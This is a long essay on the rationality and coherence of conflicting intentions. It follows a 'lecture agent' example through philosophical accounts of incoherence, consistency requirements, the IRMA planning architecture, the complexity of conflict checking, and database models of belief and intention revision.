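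Worsnip accepts that people can be akratic while seeing clearly what they are doing. He proposes that incoherence comes in degrees, which match the strength of the disposition to give up one of the conflicting attitudes. He prefers this to denying that an akratic person really believes he ought to apologise, which he thinks stretches the ordinary notion of such a belief too far, and to saying that akrasia isn't incoherent at all, which he finds too drastic. Someone who says that charity doesn't save lives, despite conclusive evidence that it does, is harder to make sense of than someone who says that he ought to give away most of his earnings but won't. In akrasia something sometimes blocks the disposition, but in the most incoherent cases nothing can.

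Worsnip doesn't say how strong the disposition is for conflicting intentions. He is inclined to think that nobody could sustain some kinds of incoherence under full transparency, but he allows for a version of his view on which the disposition can always be blocked. On that version, a father who has promised to be at two children's matches at the same hour might keep intending to attend both, because he can't bear to disappoint either child. On Lee's view, he can't intend both while he has the clash in mind.

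### Fink's objection

Fink objects that Worsnip's test can't assess every combination of attitudes. Suppose you intend to fix your car but have no belief that you intend to. To be fully aware of this combination, you would have to believe that you intend to fix the car, and you would then no longer have the combination. The test therefore can't show whether you could sustain it.

Worsnip could respond by treating any combination as coherent if nobody can be fully aware of having it. Fink thinks this is ad hoc. He also doubts that anyone can be aware of holding contradictory intentions, and if he is right, the revised account would wrongly classify them as coherent. Lee's view strengthens this worry because it implies that nobody has two plainly contradictory intentions while both are active.

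Alternatively, Worsnip could weaken his notion of awareness so that you can be aware of an attitude without believing that you have it. You could then be aware both that you intend to fix your car and that you don't believe you intend to. Fink argues that this would be very hard to sustain, so you would be disposed to form the missing belief. Under the revised account, you would therefore be incoherent merely for having an intention without a belief about it. Forming the belief wouldn't help, because it is another attitude that would require a further belief, and so on without end. Having even one attitude would then be enough to make you incoherent.

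This regress is a problem for the weakened account but not for Worsnip's own, which builds belief into awareness. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, also makes a simpler objection to Worsnip's own account. Someone who wants to go skiing but has no belief about this desire isn't irrational, yet he would come to believe he has the desire if he became fully aware of it. Worsnip's account therefore seems to count him as incoherent. A defender could reply that forming this belief is part of becoming aware of the desire, and that wanting to ski puts no pressure on him to change his mind.

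Even if that reply fails, the objection concerns beliefs an agent lacks about its own attitudes. The lecture agent's conflict is about a visitor, a car and some roads, and the agent can become aware of all the attitudes involved without changing any.

### Coherence as joint satisfiability

Fullhart and Martinez think that Worsnip has found a useful sign of incoherence but has not explained what incoherence is. People who discover that their attitudes are incoherent see that something has to change and reason about what it should be, rather than just moving from one attitude to another as the thought of snow might make someone think of Christmas. The natural explanation is that they have noticed the incoherence. But if incoherence explains their disposition to revise their attitudes, Worsnip can't also use that disposition to explain incoherence without circularity.

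Worsnip answers a related charge by saying that he can describe the dispositions without mentioning coherence. This may show that his definition isn't circular, but it doesn't explain why people have these dispositions. He leaves open whether the dispositions need a deeper explanation.

Fullhart and Martinez propose an account that doesn't mention awareness. They begin with a psychological profile, which is a partial description of an agent's mental states at a given time. A profile P is coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world in which:

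1. every attitude in P is satisfied, and
2. P still correctly describes the agent's mind.

A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent carries it out. When P contains only beliefs and intentions, the first condition is in effect Bratman's strong consistency. There is no possible world in which the lecture agent's beliefs about times and distances are true and the agent carries out its three intentions. Its profile is therefore incoherent at 11:10, before the agent has added anything up, and just as incoherent at 11:20.

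The second condition deals with missing attitudes. Suppose a traveller intends to fly home and believes she will do so only if she now intends to take a taxi, but she does not intend to take one. In any world where her belief is true and she flies home, she intends to take a taxi, so her present profile does not describe her in that world.

This account also separates having a conflict from failing to infer that one has it. Someone who believes p and believes that if p then q can coherently fail to believe q, because both beliefs might be true in a world where he never draws the conclusion. Fullhart and Martinez think he becomes incoherent only if he also cares whether q, meaning that he wants to believe q if and only if it is true. Similarly, the lecture agent's failure to conclude that it can't do everything is not incoherent in itself. If the agent cares whether it can do everything, the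 failure adds a second incoherence to the one among its plans, because in any world where its beliefs about the times are true and it gets what it wants, it has drawn the conclusion.

The account also explains why awareness of a conflict usually makes people change their minds. It holds that having an attitude commits an agent, in some sense, to that attitude's being satisfied. If it becomes transparent to the agent that its attitudes can't all be satisfied unless it changes its mind, it will be disposed to revise them. "Transparent" means that the agent sees the impossibility as well as knowing which attitudes it has. This fits the lecture agent, which has no reason to change its plans until it has done the calculation.

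Fullhart and Martinez have more trouble with conflicting desires. If you want to stay at a party and also want to leave, no possible world satisfies both desires, yet nothing seems wrong with you. They reply that you probably want to stay to have fun and to leave to get some sleep, and that in some possible world you could do both. They accept that you are incoherent if you want both to stay and to leave for their own sake. Worsnip's account distinguishes desire from intention more easily, since people can knowingly go on wanting incompatible things. Akrasia is difficult for both accounts. It can be true that you ought to apologise even if you don't intend to, so Fullhart and Martinez suggest that akrasia may not be incoherence at all.

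Fink's 2023 account falls between these two. Like Fullhart and Martinez, he starts from attitudes that can't all succeed, but he adds that the agent must be able to infer the contradiction, even if it hasn't done so. So it matters whether the lecture agent could work out the conflict if it brought the relevant facts to mind and used its full logical abilities.

### Showing an agent its conflict

These accounts bear on an obvious test for a conflict, which is to show it to the agent and see what it drops. One way to do this with the lecture agent is to list its intentions and its beliefs about the travel times, which makes its attitudes transparent but leaves it to infer that it can't return the car before 13:05. The other is to tell it that conclusion.

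The second method can mislead the tester. Suppose the agent's conflict was factual because it thought the drive from the station to the depot took 30 minutes. If someone it trusted said it would be late, it would probably change its plans just as readily. To show that the conflict was latent, the tester has to reach the conclusion using only what the agent already believed.

On Worsnip's account, an agent that keeps all of its plans after seeing the list may simply not have added up the times, so keeping them doesn't show that they are compatible. If it keeps them after accepting that they conflict, either something is blocking its disposition to revise them or at least one of its apparent intentions was something weaker. If it does change its mind, it may drop a belief instead of an intention, so the tester should also ask what it now believes about the roads.

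Lee's view implies that the test can remove the conflict it is meant to detect. Once the agent has all the relevant attitudes active and sees that they clash, it no longer has them all. If it then says that it doesn't intend to return the car by 13:00, that is evidence about what it intends now, but it may well have intended to return the car on time until a minute earlier.

On Fullhart and Martinez's account, anyone who can do the arithmetic can tell from a record of an agent's beliefs and intentions whether its plans conflict, without seeing how the agent reacts. The reaction can still show whether the agent understood the conflict and which commitment it is most willing to give up.

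## Whether an unnoticed conflict is a failure of rationality

At 11:10 the lecture agent has three intentions that it can't carry out together, but it hasn't worked this out. Whether it is being irrational depends partly on how we state the rule against conflicting intentions. The agent is already breaking some versions of the rule, but it breaks others only once it believes that its plans conflict.

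### Rival versions of the requirement

The lecture agent violates Bratman's strong consistency at 11:10, because that requirement takes no account of whether the agent has noticed the conflict.

Many philosophers prefer a rule that depends on the agent's beliefs about the conflict. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, calls the usual version End Consistency. If you intend one end and believe that a second end would make the first fail if it came about, End Consistency requires you not to intend the second. The woman with the dentist's appointment satisfies this rule when she promises to go to the school play, because she has not connected the two. She breaks it only if she sees the clash and keeps both intentions.

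End Consistency is harder to apply to the lecture agent, because the rule compares two ends at a time and any two of the agent's errands are compatible. Even at 11:20, after doing the calculation, the agent doesn't believe that collecting the visitor would by itself make the car late. The rule applies to the conflict only if the agent also intends the combination of staying for the lecture and collecting the visitor. That combination is a single end, and the agent believes that achieving it would make the car late. Van Hees and Roy's requirement that agents combine their intentions would require the agent to intend this combination.

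Núñez suggests an alternative, End-Intention Consistency, which forbids you to intend the second end if you believe that *intending* it would make the first end fail. The lecture agent also satisfies this rule at 11:10. By 11:20 it probably doesn't. If it expects to carry out whatever it plans for the lecture and the visitor, it will believe that intending to do both makes the car late.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose an insomniac intends to be asleep by midnight and believes that intending to get up at five would keep her awake worrying about the alarm. Sleeping by midnight and getting up at five are compatible, so End Consistency allows her to intend both, but End-Intention Consistency does not.

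| Requirement | Lecture agent at 11:10 | Lecture agent at 11:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consistency | Violated | Violated |
| End Consistency, for combined ends | Satisfied | Violated |
| End-Intention Consistency, for combined ends | Satisfied | Violated if it expects to carry out its plans for the lecture and the visitor |

In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), the philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that it is irrational to intend ends you believe to be incompatible. An unnoticed conflict would not violate a requirement against doing so, because the agent does not believe the ends are incompatible.

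### The case for excusing the agent

Gilbert Harman's work on belief gives one reason to prefer a rule that mentions the agent's own view of the conflict. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) distinguishes logic, which concerns what follows from what, from reasoning, which is a procedure for changing one's view. Suppose you believe p and believe that if p then q. These beliefs imply q, but it doesn't follow that you should infer q. If q is absurd, you may do better to give up one of the other beliefs, and if q is trivial, there may be no point in adding it. A finite mind filled with unneeded consequences would have no room for anything else.

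Harman accepts the principle that we should avoid logical inconsistency, but only as a default, and he states it as a rule against continuing to believe things that one *knows* cannot all be true. Someone who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent may not have the time or ability to work out which to give up. Harman thinks she should then sometimes accept the contradiction and try to isolate it, as most people should when they meet a philosophical paradox.

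Harman sets plans and intentions aside in that paper, but a similar default for intentions would excuse the lecture agent at 11:10, because it doesn't yet know of the conflict. His exceptions apply less well to intentions, because a person can leave a paradox unresolved for years, while the agent has to drive either to the station or to the depot at noon.

The agent can also be excused because nobody can check everything. An agent with 20 intentions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to compare, and any of its beliefs might be relevant to any group. No known method can check for conflicts quickly in every case. If rationality required an agent to have no latent conflicts, few people with many plans would be rational, and none of them could be sure that they were.

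A defender of strong consistency can accept that consequence. Accuracy is the right standard for maps even though every map contains errors. An agent can't check everything, which is a good reason not to blame it for missing a conflict, but this doesn't show that its plans are sound.

### The case against excusing it

Bratman argued that intentions should be consistent because they can coordinate what we do only if they fit together. Intentions that conflict fail at this whether or not anyone has noticed. An unnoticed conflict is often worse, because an agent that sees the problem at 11:20 can ring the depot, while one that never sees it will turn up late.

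But plans also fail because of factual conflicts, and hardly anyone would call the lecture agent irrational for relying on a travel time that turned out to be wrong. Nor does a latent conflict always cause failure. If the agent has overestimated how long the drive takes, it may do everything it planned. So if a latent conflict is a failure of rationality, it must be because the agent already had all the information it needed to discover the conflict.

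The seriousness of this failure seems to depend on how hard the conflict would have been to discover. *Inconsistency, Rationality and Relativism* proposes that someone who believes a set of premises is committed to a conclusion if she ought to accept the inference. People are then committed to the fairly obvious consequences of their beliefs, but mathematicians can still withhold judgement on a theorem that nobody has proved. By this standard, someone who has two three o'clock appointments in mind is committed to the conclusion that she can't keep both. The lecture agent's case is less clear because the agent has to combine several figures and compare two routes, though it could do this with a minute or two of rough arithmetic.

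In *Change in View* (reprinted in 2008), Harman defends the more cautious principle that when your beliefs immediately imply a claim, that can be a reason to believe it. The lecture agent can't see its conflict immediately, but each step towards it is immediate once the agent has taken the previous one. Most agents would have no reason to do the sum, but this one has an interest in the answer because it intends to return a car by 13:00. The worry about cluttering the mind with trivialities therefore doesn't apply.

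### Defective plans and blameless agents

These arguments are easier to reconcile if criticising a plan is different from criticising the agent who made it. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) argues that the debate about Harman's challenge has conflated different kinds of assessment. A logical principle could be a directive for the reasoner to follow, a standard for evaluating reasoning from the outside, or a basis for praising and blaming people.

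Steinberger is writing about logic, but the distinction also helps with plans. As a standard for evaluation, strong consistency clearly implies that the lecture agent's plans are defective at 11:10. It is less useful as a directive, because an agent that doesn't know its plans conflict can't tell that it needs to change them. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on further facts, such as how much time it had and whether anything should have made it suspicious. Fullhart and Martinez's account of coherence as joint satisfiability fits evaluation best, since it includes nothing about what the agent has noticed.

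An agent may deserve blame for failing to check, and how much checking it owes plausibly depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a check would reveal a conflict, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mother thinks there is a 5% chance that she already has an appointment on the afternoon of the play, and that breaking her promise would be as bad for her as losing two hours. The expected loss is 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes. Looking at her calendar takes a few seconds, so she should look. If she promises without looking, she can be at fault even if the afternoon is free. If she looks carefully but the dentist's receptionist has written the wrong date on her card, she isn't at fault. That conflict is factual, but a latent conflict can also go unnoticed despite careful checking,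 for instance if it involves six appointments and an unusual bus timetable.

The formula is incomplete, because estimating p and L also takes time. An agent that had to decide whether each estimate was worth making would never get started. People avoid this problem by forming habits, such as looking at a calendar before promising anything. It is easier to judge whether a habit is good than to justify each decision to check.

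### Conflicts that the agent knows about

If an agent can sometimes be excused for a conflict it hasn't noticed, it might also be reasonable to keep a conflict after noticing it. The usual example is Bratman's player, who aims at a target in each of two linked video games. Núñez uses a simpler version with one game. You have two guns and two targets, and hitting either target wins and ends the game. You lose nothing by shooting at both, and doing so gives you a better chance of winning. It therefore makes sense to aim at both, even though you know you can't hit both.

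Bratman took the consistency requirement for granted and concluded that the player intends to hit neither target. His critics think the player plainly intends to hit each target, and conclude that it can be rational to have intentions one knows to be incompatible.

Núñez sets out several arguments for the critics' starting point. Trying to do something may imply intending to do it. If the player hits the first target, he seems to have hit it intentionally, which may also imply that he intended to. And intending may simply be having a settled goal. Hugh McCann defends a view of this last kind in *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints* (1991), stressing how similar settled goals and intentions are in deliberation and action. The player keeps each target in view, corrects his aim and looks for ways to improve his chances, just as he would if he intended to hit it.

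Bratman can reply that an intention also gives the agent something fixed to plan around. The player wouldn't promise a friend the prize for hitting the first target, because he isn't counting on hitting it. The lecture agent, by contrast, told the visitor that it would be at the station, and the visitor is relying on this. Whatever we call the player's attitude, his incompatible goals are harmless largely because neither he nor anyone else has planned on his achieving both.

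Kolodny offers an error theory, an explanation of why people believe in a requirement that doesn't exist. Roughly, when someone intends ends she believes are incompatible, she usually lacks a good reason for at least one of the intentions, because the effort she spends on it will be wasted. We see that something has gone wrong and mistakenly blame the inconsistency itself. In the video game, each attempt improves the player's chance of winning, so he has good reason for both.

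Núñez describes philosophers with views like Kolodny's as holding that rationality consists only in responding correctly to one's reasons, or to the reasons that one's evidence makes available. At 11:10 the lecture agent has evidence that one of its errands will fail. If evidence makes available everything the agent could infer from it, the agent is responding badly, but not if the agent has to do the inference first. So whether a latent conflict is irrational on Kolodny's view again depends on how much inference an agent is required to do.

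Núñez's own reply is to change the requirement. He models the change on an earlier revision to means-end coherence, which he illustrates with an example from John Broome. Suppose you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to do so. You know that your neighbour's donkey will wake you at six anyway, so you don't have to intend to wake then. Philosophers responded to such cases by limiting means-end coherence to means that you believe you must intend, rather than rejecting it.

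End-Intention Consistency makes a similar change. In the video game, you don't believe that intending to hit the first target would stop you from hitting the second, because you may well miss the first. But suppose the first target is so easy that you are sure you would hit it if you intended to. You would then believe that intending to hit it guaranteed missing the second, so intending both would be irrational under this requirement. Núñez argues that people can accept the requirement even if they reject End Consistency because of the video game. He knows of no counterexample to it, though he doesn't claim that it is correct.

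An agent might also keep conflicting plans because it isn't certain that they conflict. As Harman points out, a conclusion can be less probable than any of the premises that imply it. Suppose the lecture agent is 90% sure of each of its three travel times, and errors in them would be independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the agent can only be sure that the chance of a conflict is at least about 73%. If arriving late would do little harm, the agent might reasonably keep all three plans and see how the traffic is, but that would be foolish if being late meant missing a flight.

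### What consistency contributes under uncertainty

Logicians who study choice under uncertainty have proposed replacing strong consistency with a requirement about actions. In their models, an action K is the set of outcomes that choosing it leaves open, and an intention J is the set of outcomes in which it succeeds. K guarantees J if K ⊆ J, and leaves J possible if K ∩ J is nonempty. If some available action guarantees J, only actions that guarantee it are optimal for J. Otherwise, any action that leaves J possible is optimal. Intentions are *practically consistent* if a single available action is optimal for all of them.

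The player's intentions pass this test even though he can't hit both targets. Nothing he can do guarantees hitting either one, and shooting at both leaves each hit possible, so shooting at both is optimal for each intention.

Intentions can also be consistent without being practically consistent. Suppose a woman at a festival has one token, which she can exchange for a meal, a concert ticket, or entry in a draw that wins her either both or nothing. She intends to eat and to hear the concert. She could do both by winning the draw, so her intentions are consistent. But only buying the meal guarantees that she eats, and only buying the ticket guarantees that she hears the concert, so no action is optimal for both. One may doubt that she has gone wrong, since entering the draw looks sensible if the odds are good. The definition of practical consistency ignores probabilities, and a version based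 on expected value could give a different answer.

The two requirements coincide when each intention J is achievable and concerns only the agent's own actions, so that the agent's choice of action settles whether J succeeds. Every action then lies either wholly inside J or wholly outside it, and the actions inside are the optimal ones for J. If the intentions are consistent, some outcome satisfies all of them. The action containing that outcome lies inside every intention, so it is optimal for all of them. Conversely, if one action is optimal for every intention, it lies inside all of them, so any of its outcomes satisfies them all and the intentions are consistent.

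This explains why conflict matters more for the lecture agent than for the player. We can treat each complete schedule as one action. Given the travel times the agent believes, its choice of schedule determines which errands succeed, and no schedule completes all three. The agent's plans at 11:10 therefore fail both the practical test and Bratman's.

### Cognitivism about intention

Cognitivists try to derive the rules for intentions from the rules for beliefs. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, counts Harman, David Velleman, Jay Wallace and Kieran Setiya among the view's defenders, and Bratman as its most prominent critic. The simplest version relies on what Brunero calls the Strong Belief Thesis, that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Suppose someone intends to travel to New York this afternoon and also to San Francisco, but believes that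 she can't do both. According to the thesis, she also believes that she will go to both. Her beliefs can't all be true, and cognitivists say this makes her intentions irrational.

Cognitivists can agree with Bratman about the video game. The player doesn't believe he will hit the first target, so on their view he doesn't intend to.

The thesis is controversial. Brunero describes a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he will manage it. Harman replies that the man intends only to *try* to lift it. Brunero objects that this reply would wrongly clear the man of incoherence. If he believes he can lift the log only by bending his knees, and doesn't intend to bend them, he is incoherent. But he can try to lift it with straight legs, so if he intends only to try, he hasn't left out anything he thinks necessary.

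A similar problem arises for consistency. If the man intends to keep his legs straight, that intention conflicts with lifting the log but not with trying to lift it. Velleman would say that lifting the log is one of the man's goals, not part of his plans, and that the Strong Belief Thesis applies only to plans. Brunero replies that means-end coherence applies to goals too, so the cognitivist still can't explain what is wrong.

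Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't show whether a latent conflict is irrational. At 11:10, the lecture agent would believe that it will stay until noon, collect the visitor and return the car on time. These beliefs are inconsistent with its beliefs about the travel times, but a rule against believing both p and not-p wouldn't apply, because the agent doesn't believe any statement and its negation. A cognitivist could add a principle that Brunero calls Closure, which requires someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, to believe q. Applied repeatedly, Closure would require the agent to conclude that the car will be late, which contradicts its belief that the car will be on time.

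However, closure requires us to believe all the trivial conclusions that Harman wanted to keep out of our minds. If the rule for beliefs covers only inconsistencies that the believer knows about, then under cognitivism the lecture agent is not irrational until it has done the sum. Harman defended both cognitivism and a rule of that kind, so his views together seem to imply this.

Fragmented beliefs make the problem harder. On the Strong Belief Thesis, the person who intends to keep the electricity off while repairing a light fitting, and also to send a report from the desktop computer, believes they will do both. They also believe that the computer needs mains power, but that belief is in a fragment that doesn't guide their planning of the report. If rationality requires consistency only within each fragment, the conflict isn't irrational, and people could avoid criticism by keeping their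 beliefs apart. If it requires consistency across all fragments, the conflict is irrational, even though the person may be unable to see it until something brings the two sets of beliefs together. The wider requirement is more plausible as a standard for evaluating beliefs than as a directive, since inconsistent beliefs can't all be true however they are stored.

But even the wider requirement may be too strict for beliefs. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, imagines a visitor's book in which each of your friends writes an interesting fact. It seems rational to believe every entry. The last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken, and it seems rational to believe that too, although the entries can't all be true. Refusing to believe the last friend would be dogmatic, and choosing a few earlier entries to reject would be arbitrary.

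A similar problem arises for intentions. Suppose a woman intends to run 30 errands this month and has a 95% chance of completing each, independently of the others. Her chance of completing all of them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. She may reasonably believe that she will fail to complete at least one, but she has no reason to give up any particular errand. If B includes that belief, her intentions violate strong consistency, which is another reason to keep an agent's expectations about its own conduct out of B. Cognitivists can't easily exclude these expectations, because they appeal to them to explain what is wrong with conflicting intentions.

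Cognitivism also has trouble explaining how an agent should resolve a conflict it has found. Brunero argues that, in the case of means-end coherence, cognitivism gives the wrong results about which ways of resolving incoherence are rational once we take account of all the requirements on belief. A similar problem arises for the lecture agent at 11:20. Suppose it has never left a lecture early. Its evidence then favours believing that it will stay to the end and return the car late. If the conflict were only between beliefs, the agent should keep the better-supported ones and give up the belief that the car will be on time. But it can also rationally decide to leave the lecture at 11:35.

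## Checking new intentions against plans already held

The lecture agent could have avoided its problem by checking for conflicts when it agreed to collect the visitor. It only had to compare the new errand with its two existing plans, to attend the lecture and to return the car. Many designs for artificial agents include such a check. "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" (1988) presents the best-known design and acknowledges that the check will sometimes fail.

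### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues designed for an agent with too little time to weigh every option. The world changes while the agent thinks, so a long deliberation may end in a decision that no longer suits the situation. Their design therefore uses the agent's existing plans to limit what it thinks about. Later writers call the design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

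The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted and a library of recipes. Several processes draw on these stores:

- The means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in partial plans. It can run at any time, but it must run before a plan becomes means-end incoherent.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, such as a chance to satisfy a desire or a threat to avoid.
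- The compatibility filter removes options that are inconsistent with plans the agent already holds.
- The override mechanism runs alongside the filter and rescues some of the options that the filter removes.
- Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces a new intention, which joins the agent's plans.

Suppose the lecture agent already plans to attend the lecture and return the hire car when a message arrives about a visitor, who will be at the station from 12:00 to 12:30 that day. The opportunity analyser proposes collecting the visitor in person. The filter compares this option first with the lecture and then with returning the car, and finds no conflict either time. In deliberation, the agent weighs going in person against sending a taxi and decides to go. The means-end reasoner then proposes driving the hire car to the station, and this option goes through the same filter.

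If the visitor had wanted to be met at 11:30, the filter would have removed the option because the agent will be in the lecture then. Normally the agent would not consider it further. But if the visitor were the agent's employer, the override mechanism might send the option to deliberation anyway. The agent would then compare the meeting with the lecture and might still choose the lecture.

### Leaky and clogged filters

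The filter is meant to save the agent work, so it is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest two ways to achieve this. The designer could restrict the filter to kinds of incompatibility that a program can detect quickly, such as some overlaps in time and place, or use rough rules that are usually right. They admit that a filter using rough rules may be "leaky", missing conflicts by letting through incompatible options, or "clogged", raising false alarms by blocking compatible ones.

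The lecture agent's filter is leaky because it compares the new errand with only one old errand at a time. A filter that required a free hour between errands in different places would be clogged. It would reject the visitor errand because of the lecture alone, although the drive takes only 25 minutes. In this case the crude rule would have prevented the conflict, but only by luck.

A leaky filter can directly cause latent conflict. If it lets through an incompatible option and deliberation selects that option, the agent adopts it without having inferred that it clashes with its other plans. The agent might notice the clash while deliberating, but deliberation in this design is meant to weigh options, not to test whether they fit with existing plans.

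If the filter wrongly blocks an attractive option, the override mechanism may still send it to deliberation. But the override affects only blocked options, so the design has no remedy when the filter lets through an option it should have blocked.

An unnoticed conflict can also cause the filter to reject useful options later. Suppose a colleague offers to collect the visitor. Accepting is incompatible with the agent's plan to go in person, so the filter rejects the one option that would have resolved the conflict.

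Even a perfect filter wouldn't help an agent whose plans already conflict. Such a filter tests whether the agent could carry out the new option together with all of its existing plans, so every new option would fail, including buying a newspaper. The agent therefore has to test its existing plans before it blames the new option.

The filter also runs only when the agent has a new option to check. In the version of the example where the agent hears the correct travel time on the radio, its plans come into conflict without any new option. Bratman and colleagues recognise that an agent needs a way to monitor its existing plans as its beliefs change, but they leave the design to others.

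### What checking costs

Comparing all 190 pairs among 20 intentions takes little computation if each comparison is simple, but it misses conflicts that arise only among three or more intentions together. Testing every group of two or more would require 1,048,555 tests.

A single test of the whole set is enough, because if all 20 intentions can succeed together, so can every smaller group of them. This test would catch the lecture agent's three-way conflict, but it can be very hard to carry out.

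Suppose the agent's beliefs and intentions are written in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". The test is then whether some assignment of true and false to the simple statements makes everything on the list true. This is the problem of propositional satisfiability, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 to be NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

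Showing that plans fit together is often easier than showing that they conflict, because one workable schedule proves that they fit, while proving a conflict means ruling out every schedule. The lecture agent has only two orders to consider for the station and the depot, but ten errands can be done in 3,628,800 orders. Good programs rule out many orders at once and solve many large practical problems, but no known program is fast on every problem.

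The task is harder still when the agent has fixed its goals but not the steps. In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Planning is this hard partly because plans can be extremely long. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into 1,048,576 states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

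Results like this counted against planning programs in the debate over how to build agents. As Schut and Wooldridge (2002) recount in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, critics argued from the mid-1980s that explicit symbolic reasoning was too slow for agents that must act in real time.

Replaying a plan takes little computation when all its steps are given. For each step, the program checks that the preconditions hold and then applies the effects. After the last step, it checks that the goals are met. A plan of 100 steps with five preconditions each needs only 500 precondition checks.

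| Check | What it settles | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare intentions in pairs | Whether any two conflict | 190 comparisons for 20 intentions |
| Test the whole set in propositional logic | Whether all can succeed together | NP-complete |
| Look for any plan that achieves all the ends | Whether the ends are jointly achievable | PSPACE-complete |
| Replay one complete plan | Whether that plan works | Grows roughly in line with the plan's length |

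A failed replay shows only that one plan doesn't work. But an agent can avoid conflicts by refusing to adopt a new errand until it has written out a complete, workable schedule that includes it. The lecture agent would have found that neither order of errands worked. This policy never misses a conflict if the agent's beliefs are true and the schedule includes everything it intends. It can produce false alarms, because the agent may give up before it finds a schedule that works.

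### A store of beliefs and a store of intentions

Yoav Shoham proposed treating the problem as database management. A planner, whose inner workings don't matter, sends dated beliefs to one database and dated actions to another. Each database must be consistent, both internally and with the other. According to *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, Shoham developed these ideas further with Jacob Banks and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely in a calendar application called Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

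Shoham stated three conditions informally:

1. If one intended action immediately follows another, the effects of the earlier one must not contradict the preconditions of the later one.
2. An agent that intends an action must not believe that its preconditions fail to hold.
3. An agent that intends an action believes that its effects will follow.

These conditions are easy to get wrong when turning them into logic. Thomas Icard and colleagues required a possible course of events in which each intended action's precondition holds at the time of the action. *AGM-Style Revision* gives a counterexample, in which a researcher intends to attend a workshop and then a conference but has money for only one. In one possible course of events, she stays at home during the workshop. She has enough money for the workshop when it begins and, because she doesn't go, still has enough for the conference. Both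 preconditions hold, so her intentions pass the test even though she can't afford both events, because the test checks the actions separately and ignores what each one uses up.

van Zee and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving each sequence of actions a precondition of its own. They write an intention as a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent intends to do action a at time t. Let I be a set of intentions for the times t₁ < … < tₙ. The set satisfies the coherence condition if the agent's beliefs do not rule out

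Cohere(I) = ◊₀ ⋁ pre( a(t₁), a(t₁+1), …, a(tₙ) ) at time t₁.

Here a(t) is the intended action if the agent has one for time t, and otherwise any action available to it. The formula pre(…) is the precondition for doing all of these actions in order. The symbol ⋁ means that at least one way of filling the free times satisfies it, and ◊₀ means that this is possible as things stand at time 0. If SB is the set of beliefs that don't depend on what the agent decides to do, the two databases are coherent when

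SB ⊬ ¬Cohere(I),

that is, when the agent's beliefs do not entail that Cohere(I) is false. The formula can become very long. With ten available actions and six free times, there are a million ways to fill the gaps.

When a new item arrives, the agent revises its beliefs first, without regard to its intentions, so that wanting to do something never counts as evidence that it is possible. It then revises its intentions according to five rules:

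1. The resulting intentions must be coherent with its beliefs.
2. If the new intention is coherent on its own, the agent adopts it, even if it has to drop all the others.
3. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps everything.
4. The agent adds nothing except the new intention.
5. The agent drops no more than it has to, so restoring any of the dropped intentions would make the set incoherent.

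Suppose Bobby the robot intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and then receives a new intention to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. The database allows only one action at a time, so Bobby must drop the intention to cook. Bobby can't afford both food and equipment, so the intention to buy food must be dropped too, leaving only the intention to buy equipment.

If Bobby intends to buy both and then learns that it can't afford to, the rules allow it to keep either purchase. Van Zee and colleagues describe one way to choose, which is to go through the old intentions in chronological order and keep each one that still fits. Bobby would then keep the food. Neither the importance of the intentions nor the number dropped affects the result. Suppose an agent learns that it has only 50 euros for three purchases, one costing 45 euros today and two costing 25 euros each later in the week.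 It would keep today's purchase and drop the other two, even if they mattered more.

The order in which news arrives can also matter. In another of their examples, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also forms an intention to see a film instead of eating. If it considers both changes at once, it keeps the dentist appointment and adds the film. But if it considers the news about eating first, it may drop the appointment to save the meal, then drop the meal for the film, and so miss the dentist unnecessarily.

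Under these rules, the lecture agent would keep its new intention, the visitor, and drop either the lecture or the car. By default, Bratman and colleagues' filter instead protects the old plans and rejects the new option. The two approaches are compatible because van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent has already decided to accept the new intention. The filter helps with that decision, and the revision rules determine what the agent must then drop.

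### Why this logic has no room for latent conflict

Van Zee and colleagues define the belief database to contain everything that follows from its contents. This again assumes logical omniscience, so every conflict the coherence condition detects is a believed conflict.

The difficulty appears in their discussion of a Bobby that can afford both purchases only by robbing a bank. They describe Bobby as unaware of the robbery, although it follows from Bobby's beliefs and intentions. But under their definitions, Bobby believes everything that follows from these, including that it will rob the bank. The logic can represent that Bobby doesn't intend the robbery, but not that Bobby is unaware of it.

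They mention the alternative of storing a finite list of beliefs without adding all the consequences. Such a list would allow for latent conflict, but it would also require an account of which inferences the agent has made, and their logic doesn't include one.

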